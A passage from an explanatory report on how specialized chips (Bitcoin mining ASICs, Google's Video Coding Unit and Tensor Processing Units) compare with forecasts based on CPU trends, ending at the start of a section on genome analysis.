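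The network's hash rate can fall even as mining machines become more efficient. ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that the hash rate fell from over 1,000 exahashes a second in late 2025 to about 868 in late July 2026, as mining companies sold bitcoins and turned their power supply over to AI data centres. Difficulty fell by about a fifth from its peak and then recovered somewhat. It dropped another 9% on 14 November, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026). Manufacturers released their most efficient machines yet that same year.

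### Forecasting with old machines

During the price boom of 2017, news articles predicted that Bitcoin would use as much electricity as the United States in 2019 and all the world's energy in 2020. *Bitcoin energy use*, a commentary from the International Energy Agency, collected these predictions and estimated that Bitcoin used about 45 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2018. The world uses more than 20,000 TWh of electricity a year.

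Mora, Rollins and colleagues (2018) published a more careful-looking forecast in *Nature Climate Change*. *Bitcoin emissions alone could push global warming above 2°C* concluded that this could happen in less than three decades if people adopted Bitcoin as they had adopted other widely used technologies. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2019), in *Implausible projections overestimate near-term Bitcoin CO2 emissions*, rebuilt the calculation to see where it went wrong.

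The original model assigned each block mined in 2017 a machine chosen with equal probability from a list of 62, including some released in January 2013. The least efficient machine used about 9,400 J/TH and the most efficient about 90, so a few old machines accounted for most of the estimated electricity use. In reality, almost nobody could afford to run them. When Masanet and colleagues removed machines that would have lost money at an operating cost of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the estimate for 2017 fell from 114 TWh to 28. Even at 1 cent, less than the cheapest electricity miners reported, it fell to 62.

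The projection then kept the energy per transaction at its 2017 level for a hundred years, in effect assuming that mining chips would never improve. It also multiplied that figure by the number of transactions, although the energy needed to mine a block does not depend on how many transactions it holds.

Most of the error, though, came from the assumed growth in transactions rather than from chips. The slowest of the three scenarios had Bitcoin transactions growing 76-fold by 2023, which at the model's 665 kilograms of CO2 per transaction means more than 5 billion tonnes of emissions that year. For mid-2024, the Cambridge group estimates 40 million tonnes based on the energy sources miners report, or 70 million based on an older map of where miners are. The forecast was about a hundred times too high, and the old machines account for roughly a factor of four of that. Mora's group published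 a reply to Masanet and colleagues in the same journal.

Both hardware mistakes are easy to make with any technology that is replaced this quickly. Here they made the forecast of energy use too high. The hypothetical forecaster of 2012, who also expected hardware to continue much as before, would have greatly underestimated mining efficiency.

### Coins designed to keep chips out

Some developers wanted ordinary people to be able to keep mining at home, so they tried to write functions that no specialized chip could speed up much. The usual approach is to make each trial use a lot of memory. A custom chip saves little energy on memory access, as the earlier comparison of energy use for arithmetic and DRAM showed, so its advantage should be much smaller than on SHA-256.

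Litecoin, launched in October 2011, used a function called scrypt, which needs more memory than SHA-256. In December 2013, 11 months after the first Avalon machine reached a customer, the company Gridseed introduced a chip that could compute both functions, according to the Bitcoin Wiki. Six months later Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, visited a building in Shenzhen that was producing more than a quarter of all new Bitcoin mining power. A workshop on the first floor was making scrypt machines equal to a quarter of Litecoin's new capacity. He concluded that scrypt had been "not resistant enough" to specialized chips.

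Later designs required more memory, but manufacturers still built chips for them. Ethereum launched in July 2015 with a function called Ethash, and Bitmain announced a miner for it in April 2018. Zcash launched in October 2016 with Equihash, and Bitmain announced a miner for that in May 2018. The three functions thus went 26, 33 and 19 months without an ASIC. Bitcoin, which was not designed to resist ASICs, went four years without one, but for the first two of those years its coins were worth too little to pay for one. The delays therefore reflect how much money mining could earn more than how well the designs resisted ASICs.

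Buterin had already given up on complete resistance in 2014. A chip maker can always remove some part of a general-purpose processor that the function does not need. What he wanted was for the chip not to be worth building. Someone who already owns a computer pays only for electricity, E, while someone who buys a mining machine pays for hardware as well, H + E. Home mining stays profitable as long as

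speedup of the special chip < (H + E) / E.

If a 7970 lasts a year and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, H is $450 and E is about $175, so the limit is 3.6. ASICMiner's chip beat the card by more than that on both energy and purchase price, so SHA-256 fails the test. A function that kept a specialized chip's advantage to a factor of two or three would pass, even after someone had built the chip.

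## Video coding: chips for YouTube

The DES cipher and Bitcoin's hash function are short, fixed calculations, so a chip built for one of them stays useful as long as people use it. A video encoder, the program or circuit that compresses video, goes through several very different steps, and every five to ten years the industry adopts a new format that takes far more computation. Specialized chips still encode video much more cheaply than CPUs do, but the size of their advantage depends on the format.

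### What an encoder does

A 1080p video at 30 frames a second contains 62 million pixels a second, far too much data to stream uncompressed. Encoders shrink it mainly by exploiting the similarity between one frame and the next. H.264, a format from 2003 that nearly every device can play, divides each frame into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels. For each block, the encoder does the following:

1. It searches earlier frames for the patch that looks most like the block.
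2. It refines the match to a quarter of a pixel by estimating the values between pixels.
3. It also tries to predict the block from its neighbours in the same frame.
4. It subtracts the better prediction from the real block, converts the difference into a set of frequencies, and rounds them off, which discards fine detail.
5. It writes the rounded numbers in a compact code that uses the fewest bits for the most common values. This is called entropy coding.

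The H.264 standard fixes how a player turns encoded video back into pictures, but engineers can make an encoder search for matches as thoroughly as they like. Encoding therefore often takes orders of magnitude longer than decoding.

The usual score for a match is the sum of absolute differences,

SAD = Σ |cᵢ − rᵢ|,

where cᵢ is a pixel in the block, rᵢ is the corresponding pixel in the candidate patch, and the sum covers all 256 pixels. The lowest score wins. Trying every position up to 16 pixels away in each direction takes 33 × 33 = 1,089 sums, or about 280,000 subtractions per block and a billion per 720p frame. The subtractions use 8-bit numbers and can all run at once, and neighbouring candidates share most of their pixels, so the search suits a fixed circuit very well. Entropy coding is much harder to speed up, because each step depends on the one before.

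### Where the 500-fold energy gap comes from

Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011; first version 2010), in *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, took a simple four-processor chip running an H.264 encoder and customized it in stages until it nearly matched an ASIC. Before any changes, the chip needed 500 times the ASIC's energy per frame, and 500 times its silicon area to reach the same speed. Finding and refining matches took 92% of the energy.

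The baseline was not unusually weak. Highly tuned software on an Intel Pentium 4 used about 2,000 millijoules per 720p frame by the paper's scaling, while the ASIC used 4 millijoules. The Intel software also took shortcuts that made its compression 20% worse.

| Version of the chip | Energy gain over the original | Remaining gap to the ASIC |
|---|---|---|
| Original processors | 1 | 500 |
| With general-purpose parallel instructions | 10 | 50 |
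| With instructions designed for each H.264 step | 160 | 3 |

The parallel instructions resembled those in ordinary CPUs and GPUs. Each instruction did between 8 and 18 operations, and the processor could issue two or three instructions together. This cut energy use tenfold, but about 90% of what remained was overhead. An instruction on the original chip used 140 picojoules, while the small additions and subtractions in H.264 need only a few tenths of a picojoule each, so even when ten or twenty of these operations shared an instruction, most of the energy went to overhead.

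Closing most of the remaining gap required hardware designed for the algorithm. For the matching step, the team built an array that computes 256 absolute differences in one clock cycle. The registers that feed it can shift the whole comparison image by a pixel in any direction, so the processor rarely has to reload data. The matching step became 200 to 300 times more efficient.

The parallel instructions barely sped up entropy coding, but custom instructions made it 17 times faster. Although entropy coding took only 1.6% of the original running time, by Amdahl's law a program can become at most about 60 times faster if that 1.6% isn't sped up.

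Hameed and colleagues expected much smaller gains on other kinds of work. A floating-point operation uses about ten times as much energy as the small integer operations in H.264, so the overhead matters less. An ASIC also saves little on a program that spends most of its energy on memory. To get gains of 100 to 1,000 times, programmers would have to rewrite their algorithms around simple, low-energy operations.

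### Google's Video Coding Unit

People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Google converts, or transcodes, each upload into a range of sizes and formats for phones, televisions and computers. VP9, a format Google introduced in 2013, needs fewer bits than H.264 for the same picture quality but much more computation. *Warehouse-Scale Video Acceleration* (Ranganathan, Stodolsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that encoding a five-second 4K clip in VP9 often took 15 minutes on several CPU cores. Google therefore made VP9 versions of only the most popular videos, some time after upload.

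Phones and GPUs already had hardware encoders, but these were designed for speed and low power rather than the best compression. Kuusela and Smullen (2021) say in *Video Coding Unit (VCU)* that these encoders needed up to five times as many bits for the same quality. Google decided to design its own chip, the Video Coding Unit (VCU).

Each VCU has ten encoder cores, three decoder cores and its own memory. Google designed the encoder core and bought the other parts ready-made. Each encoder core can encode 4K video at 60 frames a second. A machine holds 20 VCUs on ten cards, plus two ordinary CPUs that run the software.

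Memory bandwidth was the tightest constraint. To encode a frame, a core reads that frame and three earlier ones and writes one back. A 4K frame takes 11.9 megabytes, so at 60 frames a second each core moves 5 × 11.9 × 60, or about 3,600 megabytes a second. At that rate, ten cores would have used nearly all the chip's bandwidth and left too little for the decoders. Google compressed the stored frames, which roughly halved the amount of data read. It also gave each core a local memory that holds 144,000 pixels around the block it is matching, so that in VP9 the core loads each pixel at most twice per frame.

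The chip's designers put only the steps that needed a lot of computation and were unlikely to change into circuits. They left rate control, which decides how many bits to spend on each frame, in software so that engineers could keep improving it. In an early benchmark, the VCU needed 11.5% more bits than software encoders for the same quality in H.264 and 18% more in VP9. Engineers later removed the difference by tuning, without a new chip.

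### The test against CPUs and GPUs

Google compared its machines with a server containing two Intel Skylake CPUs and with the same server plus four Nvidia T4 GPUs. All of them encoded a public set of 15 test videos. The cost figures cover the purchase price and three years of running costs, mainly power.

| Machine | H.264, million pixels per second | VP9, million pixels per second | H.264 performance per dollar | VP9 performance per dollar |
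|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Skylake CPUs | 714 | 154 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Four T4 GPUs | 2,484 | – | 1.5 | – |
| 8 VCUs | 5,973 | 6,122 | 4.4 | 20.8 |
| 20 VCUs | 14,932 | 15,306 | 7.0 | 33.3 |

The VCU processes roughly 750 million pixels a second per chip in both formats. The CPU server is 4.6 times slower in VP9 because it has to execute more instructions to try VP9's extra ways of predicting a block, while the VCU has circuits for them. Nearly all the difference between the 7-fold and 33-fold gains therefore comes from the CPU server slowing down in VP9.

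The "20-33x" improvement in the paper's abstract applies only to VP9. For H.264 the improvement is 4.4-7.0x. Jon Peddie Research reprinted the results with the H.264 columns mislabelled as H.265, a newer and more demanding format that the VCU does not encode.

The VCU's advantage in H.264 is smaller still when compared with the GPUs. Eight VCUs on four cards encoded 2.9 times as much video per dollar as four T4s, and the full machine encoded 4.7 times as much. Buyers of a T4 pay for many circuits that video encoding never uses. The GPU encoders also compressed less well, so these ratios probably understate the VCU's lead. But Google ran the comparison itself and keeps its cost method confidential.

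The VCU machine's performance per watt was 6.7 times the CPU server's in H.264 and 68.9 times in VP9, where it encoded several sizes at once. The H.264 figure is far below the 500-fold gap of Hameed and colleagues. Google measured whole machines, including host CPUs and memory, and counted only the power the CPU server used above idle, which makes the CPUs look more efficient. Using the laboratory ratio as a forecast for the data centre would have overestimated the gain by a factor of more than 70.

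### What Google expected

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of how many CPUs YouTube would need, but Google's hardware plans implied one. According to a 2022 article from the news site Protocol, reposted by Abachy, Google planned its purchases on the assumption that chips would double in performance every 18 months at no extra cost. Around 2015, Partha Ranganathan, an engineering executive who helped make those plans, realized that doubling was taking four years.

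Over six years, CPUs would improve 16-fold at the planned pace of doubling every 18 months but 2.8-fold at the actual pace, so the plan would have been too optimistic by a factor of 5.7. The VCU's 7-fold gain in H.264 was enough to make up the difference. That gain equals 11 years of CPU progress at the actual pace, or 4 years at the planned one. The gain in VP9 equals 20 years at the actual pace, or 7.6 at the planned one. A forecaster who had extrapolated the slowdown in CPUs would have been too pessimistic about the cost of encoding video, while one who had kept to the old 18-month rule would have been closer, by luck.

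Outsiders had little warning. YouTube started the project in 2015, and management approved it in 2016, along with a request for about 40 staff. Google began installing the chips in 2018 and announced them only in 2021, according to TechSpot's *The end of Moore's law forced YouTube to make its own video chip*. Half of the main upload work ran on VCUs at launch, and all of it seven months later. The one public hint was the 2018 publication of vbench, the set of test videos that Google later used for the VCU. A Columbia University page lists Ranganathan and another project leader, Danner Stodolsky, among the people who published it.

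SemiAnalysis' *Google New Custom Silicon Replaces 10 Million Intel CPUs* estimates that the chips save 4 million to 33 million CPUs, but its figures look about 50 times too high on their own assumptions. Its lowest-demand case assumes that every video is 1080p at 30 frames a second, and gives 904,000 CPUs for H.264 and about 4.2 million for VP9. At that resolution and frame rate, 500 hours of video a minute is 30,000 videos arriving continuously, or 1.9 trillion pixels a second. A server handles 714 million pixels a second, so this takes about 2,600 servers, or 5,200 CPUs. Google Photos and Drive receive a similar volume, and making all the smaller sizes as well nearly doubles the work, which brings the total to about 19,000 CPUs for H.264 and 88,000 for VP9. These totals don't include spare capacity for busy periods or the extra work for videos with higher resolutions.

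The savings are hypothetical because Google encoded only popular videos in VP9 on CPUs before the VCU, and it would probably have continued to do so without the chip.

### New formats use up the gains

Cheaper encoding led Google to do more of it. With VCUs, Google could make both H.264 and VP9 versions of a video as soon as someone uploaded it. It also offered VP9 live streams with a five-second delay, which had been too expensive to do in software. Moving from H.264 on CPUs to VP9 on VCUs multiplied the pixels encoded per dollar by about 7 rather than 33, because VP9 takes more computation to encode. But VP9 files needed about 30% fewer bits than H.264 files.

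AV1, which the Alliance for Open Media, an industry group, standardized in 2018, is even harder to encode. Kuusela and Smullen put software encoding time at the best quality at 1 unit for H.264, 10 for VP9 and 200 for AV1. Going from VP9 to AV1 multiplies the work by 20, which would use up most of a 33-fold gain. When they also include rising resolutions and frame rates, real-time AV1 at 8K and 60 frames a second takes 8,000 times as much computation as H.264 at 1080p and 24 frames a second. Over the 15 years between the two formats, that is one doubling every 14 months, faster than even Google's old assumption about chips. Actual demand grew more slowly, because few people watch 8K video and encoders have quicker settings.

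Google began installing its first VCUs in the year AV1 became a standard, but their encoder cores handle only H.264 and VP9. Within about four years, YouTube wanted to move to AV1, and encoding in that format had to run on CPUs or wait for another chip. Google added AV1 to the second generation, which was running in thousands of servers by August 2022, with two more generations in development.

It was still useful, though. Many televisions and phones decode video with their own fixed circuits, whose long-run progress Fuchs and Wentzlaff also studied. Owners keep these devices for years, so YouTube has to keep producing the older formats, and the first VCUs can do that work.

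Other companies followed. Meta (2023) announced its first in-house video chip in May 2023, and SemiAnalysis reported that an undisclosed second version allowed Meta to use AV1 so widely in its short videos. Nvidia and AMD also sell data-centre hardware with AV1 encoders, so Google's lead over off-the-shelf products has to be measured separately for each format. According to Meta (2026), YouTube, Netflix and Meta were all streaming AV1 at scale by June 2026.

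The Alliance's next format is AV2, which engineers have developed using reference software called AVM. *AV1/AVM development at Google* (Chong, Young and colleagues, 2024) describes how YouTube's engineers estimate the hardware complexity of proposed features and look for ways to simplify them. In one case, they greatly reduced the complexity of a neural-network filter.

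## Google's Tensor Processing Unit

Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a family of chips for running neural networks, and the company built the first one because of a forecast. In 2013 its engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognizing their speech with neural networks would require Google to double its data centres, which would be very expensive with ordinary CPUs. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young et al., 2017) describes the chip that Google built instead and compares it with the CPUs and GPUs of the time.

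### From the forecast to the chip

Google had been discussing GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs for its data centres since 2006. Its engineers had concluded that the few programs able to use special hardware could run almost for free on spare servers, and that "it's hard to improve on free". But spare servers could not handle the extra load if demand doubled.

Google started a high-priority project to make an ASIC for inference, the stage at which a finished network answers requests. The target was ten times the cost-performance of GPUs. The team first tried FPGAs but dropped them because they were slower than GPUs. Google bought GPUs for training, the earlier stage that sets the network's internal numbers (its weights).

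Engineers designed, tested, built and installed the TPU in 15 months, keeping it simple to save time. The chip sits on a card that plugs into an existing server, which sends it instructions, so it needs no circuits to fetch its own. The team also left out many energy-saving features and any means of skipping multiplications by zero. *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* (Jouppi, 2016) reports that the first chips were running applications in the data centres within 22 days of testing.

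Google's forecast covered only what voice search would cost on CPUs, so the TPU did not prove it wrong. Nobody outside the company seems to have published a forecast that the TPU did prove wrong, so the comparisons with a trend line below are hypothetical.

Outsiders had some reason to expect such a chip, because engineers had been making neural-network hardware for at least 25 years. In 1995 researchers began using workstations with a custom chip called T0 for speech recognition. It was 25 times as fast at inference as an ordinary workstation, the SPARC-20. But only 25 of these machines existed, while Google's forecast implied enough work to repay the cost of designing a chip.

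### A grid of 65,536 multipliers

A typical layer of a neural network takes a list of inputs, multiplies them by a table of weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function. Nearly all the computation is multiplying and adding. Training needs floating-point numbers, but a trained network usually works well enough with 8-bit integers, and an 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one.

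The TPU has a grid of 256 × 256 small circuits, each of which can do one 8-bit multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. At 700 MHz, that makes

65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second.

The server CPU that Google used for comparison, an 18-core Intel Haswell, peaks at 2.6 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

The grid multiplies inputs by weights as follows:

1. The chip loads a tile of 256 × 256 weights into the grid, one per circuit. This takes 256 cycles, but the next tile can load while the grid is still using the current one.
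2. Inputs enter from the left, out of a 24-megabyte memory on the chip. Each row starts slightly later than the one above, so the work moves across the grid as a diagonal wave.
3. Each circuit multiplies the passing input by its own weight and adds the product to a running total from the circuit above. It then passes the input to the right and the total downwards.
4. Finished totals leave at the bottom, 256 per cycle. Another unit applies the simple function and stores the results as inputs for the next layer.

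Engineers call this design a systolic array. It saves energy on memory access because the chip reads each input once and uses it in 256 multiplications. The memories take up 37% of the chip's area, the arithmetic 30%, and the control circuits only 2%. The chip is at most half the size of the Haswell and drew 40 watts when busy, while the Haswell drew 145.

### Results on six production networks

Google tested the chip on six networks that represented 95% of its inference work. Two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every input to a layer affects every output. Two were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which handle sequences such as speech or text and carry information from one step to the next. The last two were convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same small sets of weights across an image. In July 2016, 61% of Google's TPUs ran MLPs, 29% ran LSTMs and 5% ran CNNs.

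The GPU in the comparison was Nvidia's K80, which has two chips per card, so the table compares single chips. The last column gives the number of multiply-adds the TPU does with each byte of weights it fetches from main memory.

| Network | K80 speed (CPU = 1) | TPU speed (CPU = 1) | TPU speed (K80 = 1) | Multiply-adds per byte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 2.5 | 41.0 | 16.7 | 200 |
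| MLP1 | 0.3 | 18.5 | 60.0 | 168 |
| LSTM0 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 64 |
| LSTM1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 96 |
| CNN0 | 1.6 | 40.3 | 25.4 | 2,888 |
| CNN1 | 2.7 | 71.0 | 26.3 | 1,750 |
| Geometric mean | 1.1 | 14.5 | 13.2 | – |
| Mean weighted by use | 1.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 | – |

The geometric mean counts all six networks equally, while the weighted mean weights each by how much Google used it. Under the weighted mean, the TPU's lead over the GPU barely changes, but its lead over the CPU doubles because MLP0, one of Google's most heavily used networks, ran well on the TPU.

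Deadlines explain part of the result. People were waiting for most of these answers, so the developers of MLP0 wanted 99% of requests finished within 7 milliseconds. Chips work most efficiently on large batches of requests, but large batches take longer. Under the deadline, the CPU reached 42% of its top speed on MLP0, the K80 37% and the TPU 80%. With looser deadlines, the TPU would have been 7.7 times as fast as the K80 on that network, instead of 16.7 times.

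Google does not publish what it pays for chips, so Jouppi and colleagues used performance per watt as a proxy for cost-performance. Counting only the power that the accelerators add to a server, the TPU's performance per watt was 25 to 29 times the K80's and 41 to 83 times the CPU's. Including the host server's own power lowers these ratios to 14 to 16 and 17 to 34. The TPU beat its tenfold target on either measure, if power is a good proxy for cost.

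Those ratios apply to busy chips. At 10% load, a TPU running CNN0 still used 88% of the power it used at full load, compared with 66% for the K80 GPU and 56% for the CPU. At that load, the TPU's advantage in performance per watt would be about a quarter smaller against the GPU and a third smaller against the CPU.

When Google announced the TPU in May 2016, Jouppi said it improved performance per watt by an order of magnitude, equivalent to about seven years of progress or three generations of Moore's law. Three generations in seven years implies a doubling every 2.3 years. At that rate, the 25- to 29-fold advantage over the K80 reported later equals about 11 years of progress, or about 9 when the host server is included.

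### Why most networks were short of memory bandwidth

The TPU can fetch only 34 billion bytes of weights a second from its main memory, and each 8-bit weight is one byte. If a network uses each weight n times before the chip has to fetch it again, then

operations per second ≤ 2 × 34 billion × n,

up to the maximum of 92 trillion. The grid can run at full speed only if n is about 1,350 or more.

CNNs meet this condition because they use the same weights at many places in an image. CNN0 uses each weight 2,888 times and ran at 86 trillion operations a second, 93% of the chip's maximum. MLPs and LSTMs use each weight only once per request, so n is the number of requests in a batch, which the deadline keeps small. The four MLPs and LSTMs were all limited by memory bandwidth.

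LSTM1, the network that ran no faster on the TPU than on the K80, uses each weight 96 times, so the TPU's memory bandwidth limited it to 6.5 trillion operations a second. It reached 2.8 trillion, about 3% of the chip's peak. One reason is that its weight tables measure 600 × 600 and each takes nine tiles of 256 × 256 to cover, which leaves about 40% of the grid's circuits with no useful work. Communication with the host server added time equal to another 20% of the TPU's own. The K80 has nearly five times the memory bandwidth, which makes up for its much slower arithmetic on a network like this.

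In the designers' model, quadrupling memory bandwidth made the six networks about three times as fast on average, while a faster clock helped little. A 512 × 512 grid was slightly worse than the original. It could cover LSTM1's table in four steps instead of nine, but each step took four times as long, so the total rose from 18 to 32 microseconds. The designers estimated that the K80's type of memory would have made the chip 1.9 times as fast by the geometric mean, or 3.2 times weighted by use, for about 10 more watts. They attribute the slower memory to the 15-month schedule.

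A forecaster who relied on peak speeds would have overestimated the TPU. Its peak speed is 33 times the K80's 2.8 trillion operations a second, but in measured performance it was 13 to 15 times as fast.

The measurements also allow a rough estimate of how many servers would have needed TPUs to meet the demand forecast in 2013. Each of Google's TPU servers held two Haswell CPUs and four TPUs. At the average speed in the table, four TPUs match 58 CPUs, or 29 servers. If TPUs had sped up speech recognition as much as the average network, Google could have met the demand by adding them to about one server in 29 instead of doubling its data centres. The share would have been one in seven for a network like LSTM0 and about two in five for one like LSTM1. Four TPUs increased a server's power use by less than 20%.

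### Was the comparison fair?

Jouppi and colleagues had an interest in the result, since all of them except David Patterson had worked on the TPU. They also chose the baseline, Nvidia's K80. Nvidia's Ian Buck told The Next Platform (*Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?*) that the company had designed the K80's architecture in 2009 for traditional scientific computing, before anyone had tried deep learning research on GPUs. Google compared only server chips with error-correcting memory that it could have deployed in 2015, which excluded Nvidia's newer Maxwell generation. But researchers were still using K80s widely in 2015, and the K80 used the same 28-nanometre process as the TPU, so better transistors do not explain the gap.

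Google also switched off the K80's Boost mode, which raises the clock speed from 560 to as much as 875 MHz. With Boost on, it would have had to put fewer cards in each server to keep them cool. In a test on LSTM1, Boost made the K80 1.4 times as fast but used 1.3 times the power, so performance per watt rose only 10%. If the other networks sped up as much, the TPU's 13-fold speed lead over the K80 would fall to about 9-fold.

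The CPU comparison changes more. The CPUs ran the networks in floating point, because rewriting them for 8-bit arithmetic took a lot of work. Google had rewritten one of the six, which then ran about 3.5 times as fast. If all six had sped up that much, the TPU's lead in performance per watt would have dropped from 41–83 times to 12–24 times, and its average lead in speed from 14.5 times to about 4. Much of the advantage over CPUs came from 8-bit arithmetic, which the CPUs could also have used. The K80 had no 8-bit mode, so this correction doesn't apply to that chip.

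### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded in April 2017, a few days after Google released its results. By then Nvidia was selling the Tesla P40, a newer GPU that could do 8-bit arithmetic. Huang said the P40 was 26 times as fast as the K80 at inference. Google had put the TPU at 13 times the K80's speed, so in Nvidia's headline comparison the P40 looked twice as fast as the TPU (Tyson, 2017, *Nvidia responds to Google TPU benchmarking comparison*).

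The two ratios are not directly comparable because Nvidia tested its GPUs on GoogLeNet, an image-recognition CNN, while Google's 13 is an average over six networks, most of which are not CNNs. On its two CNNs, Google found the TPU 25 and 26 times as fast as the K80. The P40 and the TPU were therefore probably about equally fast on CNNs, although Google and Nvidia did not test the same network. The Next Platform reported 560,000 inferences a second for the P40 and 280,000 for the TPU, but the TPU figure is Google's result for MLP0, which is not a CNN.

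The P40 also needed more power, with a limit of 250 watts compared with 75 for the TPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google's TPU*. At equal speed, the TPU would deliver 3.3 times the P40's performance per watt of rated power, and at half the P40's speed it would still deliver 1.7 times as much. Nvidia had also moved to a 16-nanometre process, which by itself roughly doubled performance per watt. But Google paid to design the TPU, while anyone could buy a P40 for around $5,000.

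Nvidia's P40 GPU is strong evidence that the K80 was a poor basis for a forecast. NVIDIA (2016) announced the P40 in September 2016, more than a year after Google began using the TPU. A forecaster extrapolating from the K80 at one doubling every 2.3 years would have expected a 26-fold gain to take 11 years. GPU makers achieved it in far less time, largely by adding 8-bit arithmetic, which had also helped the TPU.

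### From the first TPU to the eighth generation

The first TPU could only run networks that had already been trained. In 2017 Google announced Cloud TPUs, which customers can rent for training networks as well as running them. The seventh generation, Ironwood, followed in 2025. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said Ironwood was nearly 30 times as power-efficient as the first Cloud TPU, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood*.

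A 30-fold gain in about eight years is one doubling every 1.6 years. The gains between recent generations are much smaller than the first jump:

| Change of chip | Claimed gain in performance per watt |
|---|---|
| TPU v5e to Trillium (sixth generation) | 1.67 times |
| Trillium to Ironwood (seventh) | about 2 times |
| Ironwood to TPU 8t and 8i (eighth) | up to 2 times |

The first figure comes from Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, the second from The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*, and the third from Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*. Google's claims for successive generations don't measure its lead over other companies, and Ironwood has about the same peak 8-bit speed and memory size as Nvidia's B200 GPU.

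These gains look like a fast but ordinary trend. The first TPU beat a GPU made with the same manufacturing process by 25 to 29 times. Each later chip improved on the last by a factor of two or less, partly because of newer manufacturing. A forecaster who started from the first Cloud TPU and applied the 2.3-year doubling time that Google implied in 2016 would have expected an 11-fold gain by 2025. That forecast would have been too low by a factor of less than 3, compared with a factor of 35 for a forecast restarted from the first Bitcoin mining chips.

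Some of the newest gains again come from using narrower numbers. Google says a full cluster (a "pod") of TPU 8t chips has nearly three times the computing performance of an Ironwood pod, 121 exaflops (quintillion operations per second) against 42.5. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists the 8t's peak speed as 12.6 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) per chip in 4-bit arithmetic, and 9,600 chips at that speed make 121 exaflops. Ironwood's figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, because it has no 4-bit mode. Since 4-bit numbers double the speed of the 8t's multipliers, an 8t pod would reach about 60 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, only 1.4 times Ironwood's figure. Google does not say whether its claim of up to twice the performance per watt also counts 4-bit operations. If it does, some of that gain would be unavailable to networks that need more precision.

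Google has also specialized further by splitting the eighth generation into TPU 8t, mainly for training, and TPU 8i, mainly for serving finished models. The 8i has a lower peak speed, 10.1 petaflops, but more memory and faster access to it. Its main memory supplies 8.6 trillion bytes a second, about 250 times as much as the first TPU's. If each weight takes up four bits, the chip must use each weight it fetches about 290 times to run at full speed, compared with 1,350 for the first TPU. This eases the limit that slowed the MLPs and LSTMs in 2015.

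Large models now run on many chips at once, so Google also redesigned the network that connects them. In a group of 1,024 chips, data may have to pass through 16 links to reach the farthest chip on the older layout, but at most seven on the 8i's. Google claims that the 8i gives up to 80% more inference per dollar than Ironwood, and the 8t up to 2.7 times as much large-scale training per dollar. When performance per dollar rises more than performance per watt, the gain can reflect prices as well as engineering.

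In November 2026 Google announced two more eighth-generation systems, the 8tx for confidential inference and the 8i Max. The 8i Max has twice the computing speed, on-chip memory and memory bandwidth of the 8i because Google fits twice as much silicon into the same rack. This saves floor space but does not by itself reduce the energy per operation.

Customers have to wait months for Google's newest chips. Google unveiled Ironwood in April 2025, but in November Google Cloud said it would become generally available in the coming weeks. Google introduced the 8t and 8i in April 2026 and promised them for later that year, but in mid-November Google Cloud still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "Coming soon". Ironwood and Trillium were then the newest TPUs that customers could generally rent. A forecaster who dates progress by Google's announcements would therefore be at least seven months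 early for most users.

Google announced the first TPU only after using it for more than a year, because it had built the chip for its own services, not for sale. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports that nearly 100 customers now use TPUs, and that some install them in their own data centres.

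## Genome analysis

Google kept its video and speech forecasts internal, but genome researchers published theirs. In the early 2010s they warned that DNA sequencing machines were improving too fast for computers to keep up. Since then, engineers have built accelerators for the main steps of genome analysis, and programmers have made the CPU software much faster. The amount of DNA data has also grown more slowly than the best-known forecast assumed.

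### From fragments of DNA to variants

A sequencing machine reads a human genome of 3 billion letters in random fragments, called reads, because it cannot read the genome from end to end. Short reads have up to a few hundred letters and an error rate of about 0.1%. Long reads have thousands to millions of letters and, as of 2020, had error rates of 10–15% (Senol Cali, Kalsi and colleagues, *GenASM*). Laboratories usually collect about 30 times as many letters as the genome contains (30× coverage), so that correct readings of each letter outnumber the errors.

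The computer then works in two main stages:

1. Mapping finds where each read belongs in a reference genome. The program looks up short exact matches in an index, discards unlikely locations and aligns the read letter by letter at the rest.
2. Variant calling compares all the reads that cover each position and decides where this person's DNA differs from the reference.

The standard CPU programs are BWA-MEM for mapping and the Genome Analysis Toolkit (GATK) for variant calling.

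### A forecast of trillions of CPU hours

The cost of sequencing fell 1,000-fold between January 2008 and July 2011, according to *Sequencing the Connectome* (2012). The article gives the rate as 15-fold a year, but a 1,000-fold drop over three and a half years works out to about 7-fold a year. Either rate is far faster than Moore's law. *Bio and health informatics meets cloud* put the growth of sequencing throughput at fivefold a year, while computers doubled in speed every 18 to 24 months. At those rates, the gap would widen more than threefold every year.

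Stephens, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Big Data*, forecast the growth of sequence data to 2025. Their main projection assumed that the data would keep doubling every seven months, as it had been. They also considered doubling times of 12 months, the sequencing company Illumina's estimate, and 18 months, their figure for Moore's law. Over ten years, the three rates multiply the data by about 145,000, 1,000 and 100.

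"Big Data: Astronomical or Genomical?" (2015) projected that between 100 million and 2 billion human genomes would be sequenced by 2025. At 1,000 CPU hours per genome, calling variants in 2 billion genomes would take about 2 trillion CPU hours. To finish in a year on 100,000 CPUs, software would have to process two genomes per CPU hour, three to four orders of magnitude faster than in 2015.

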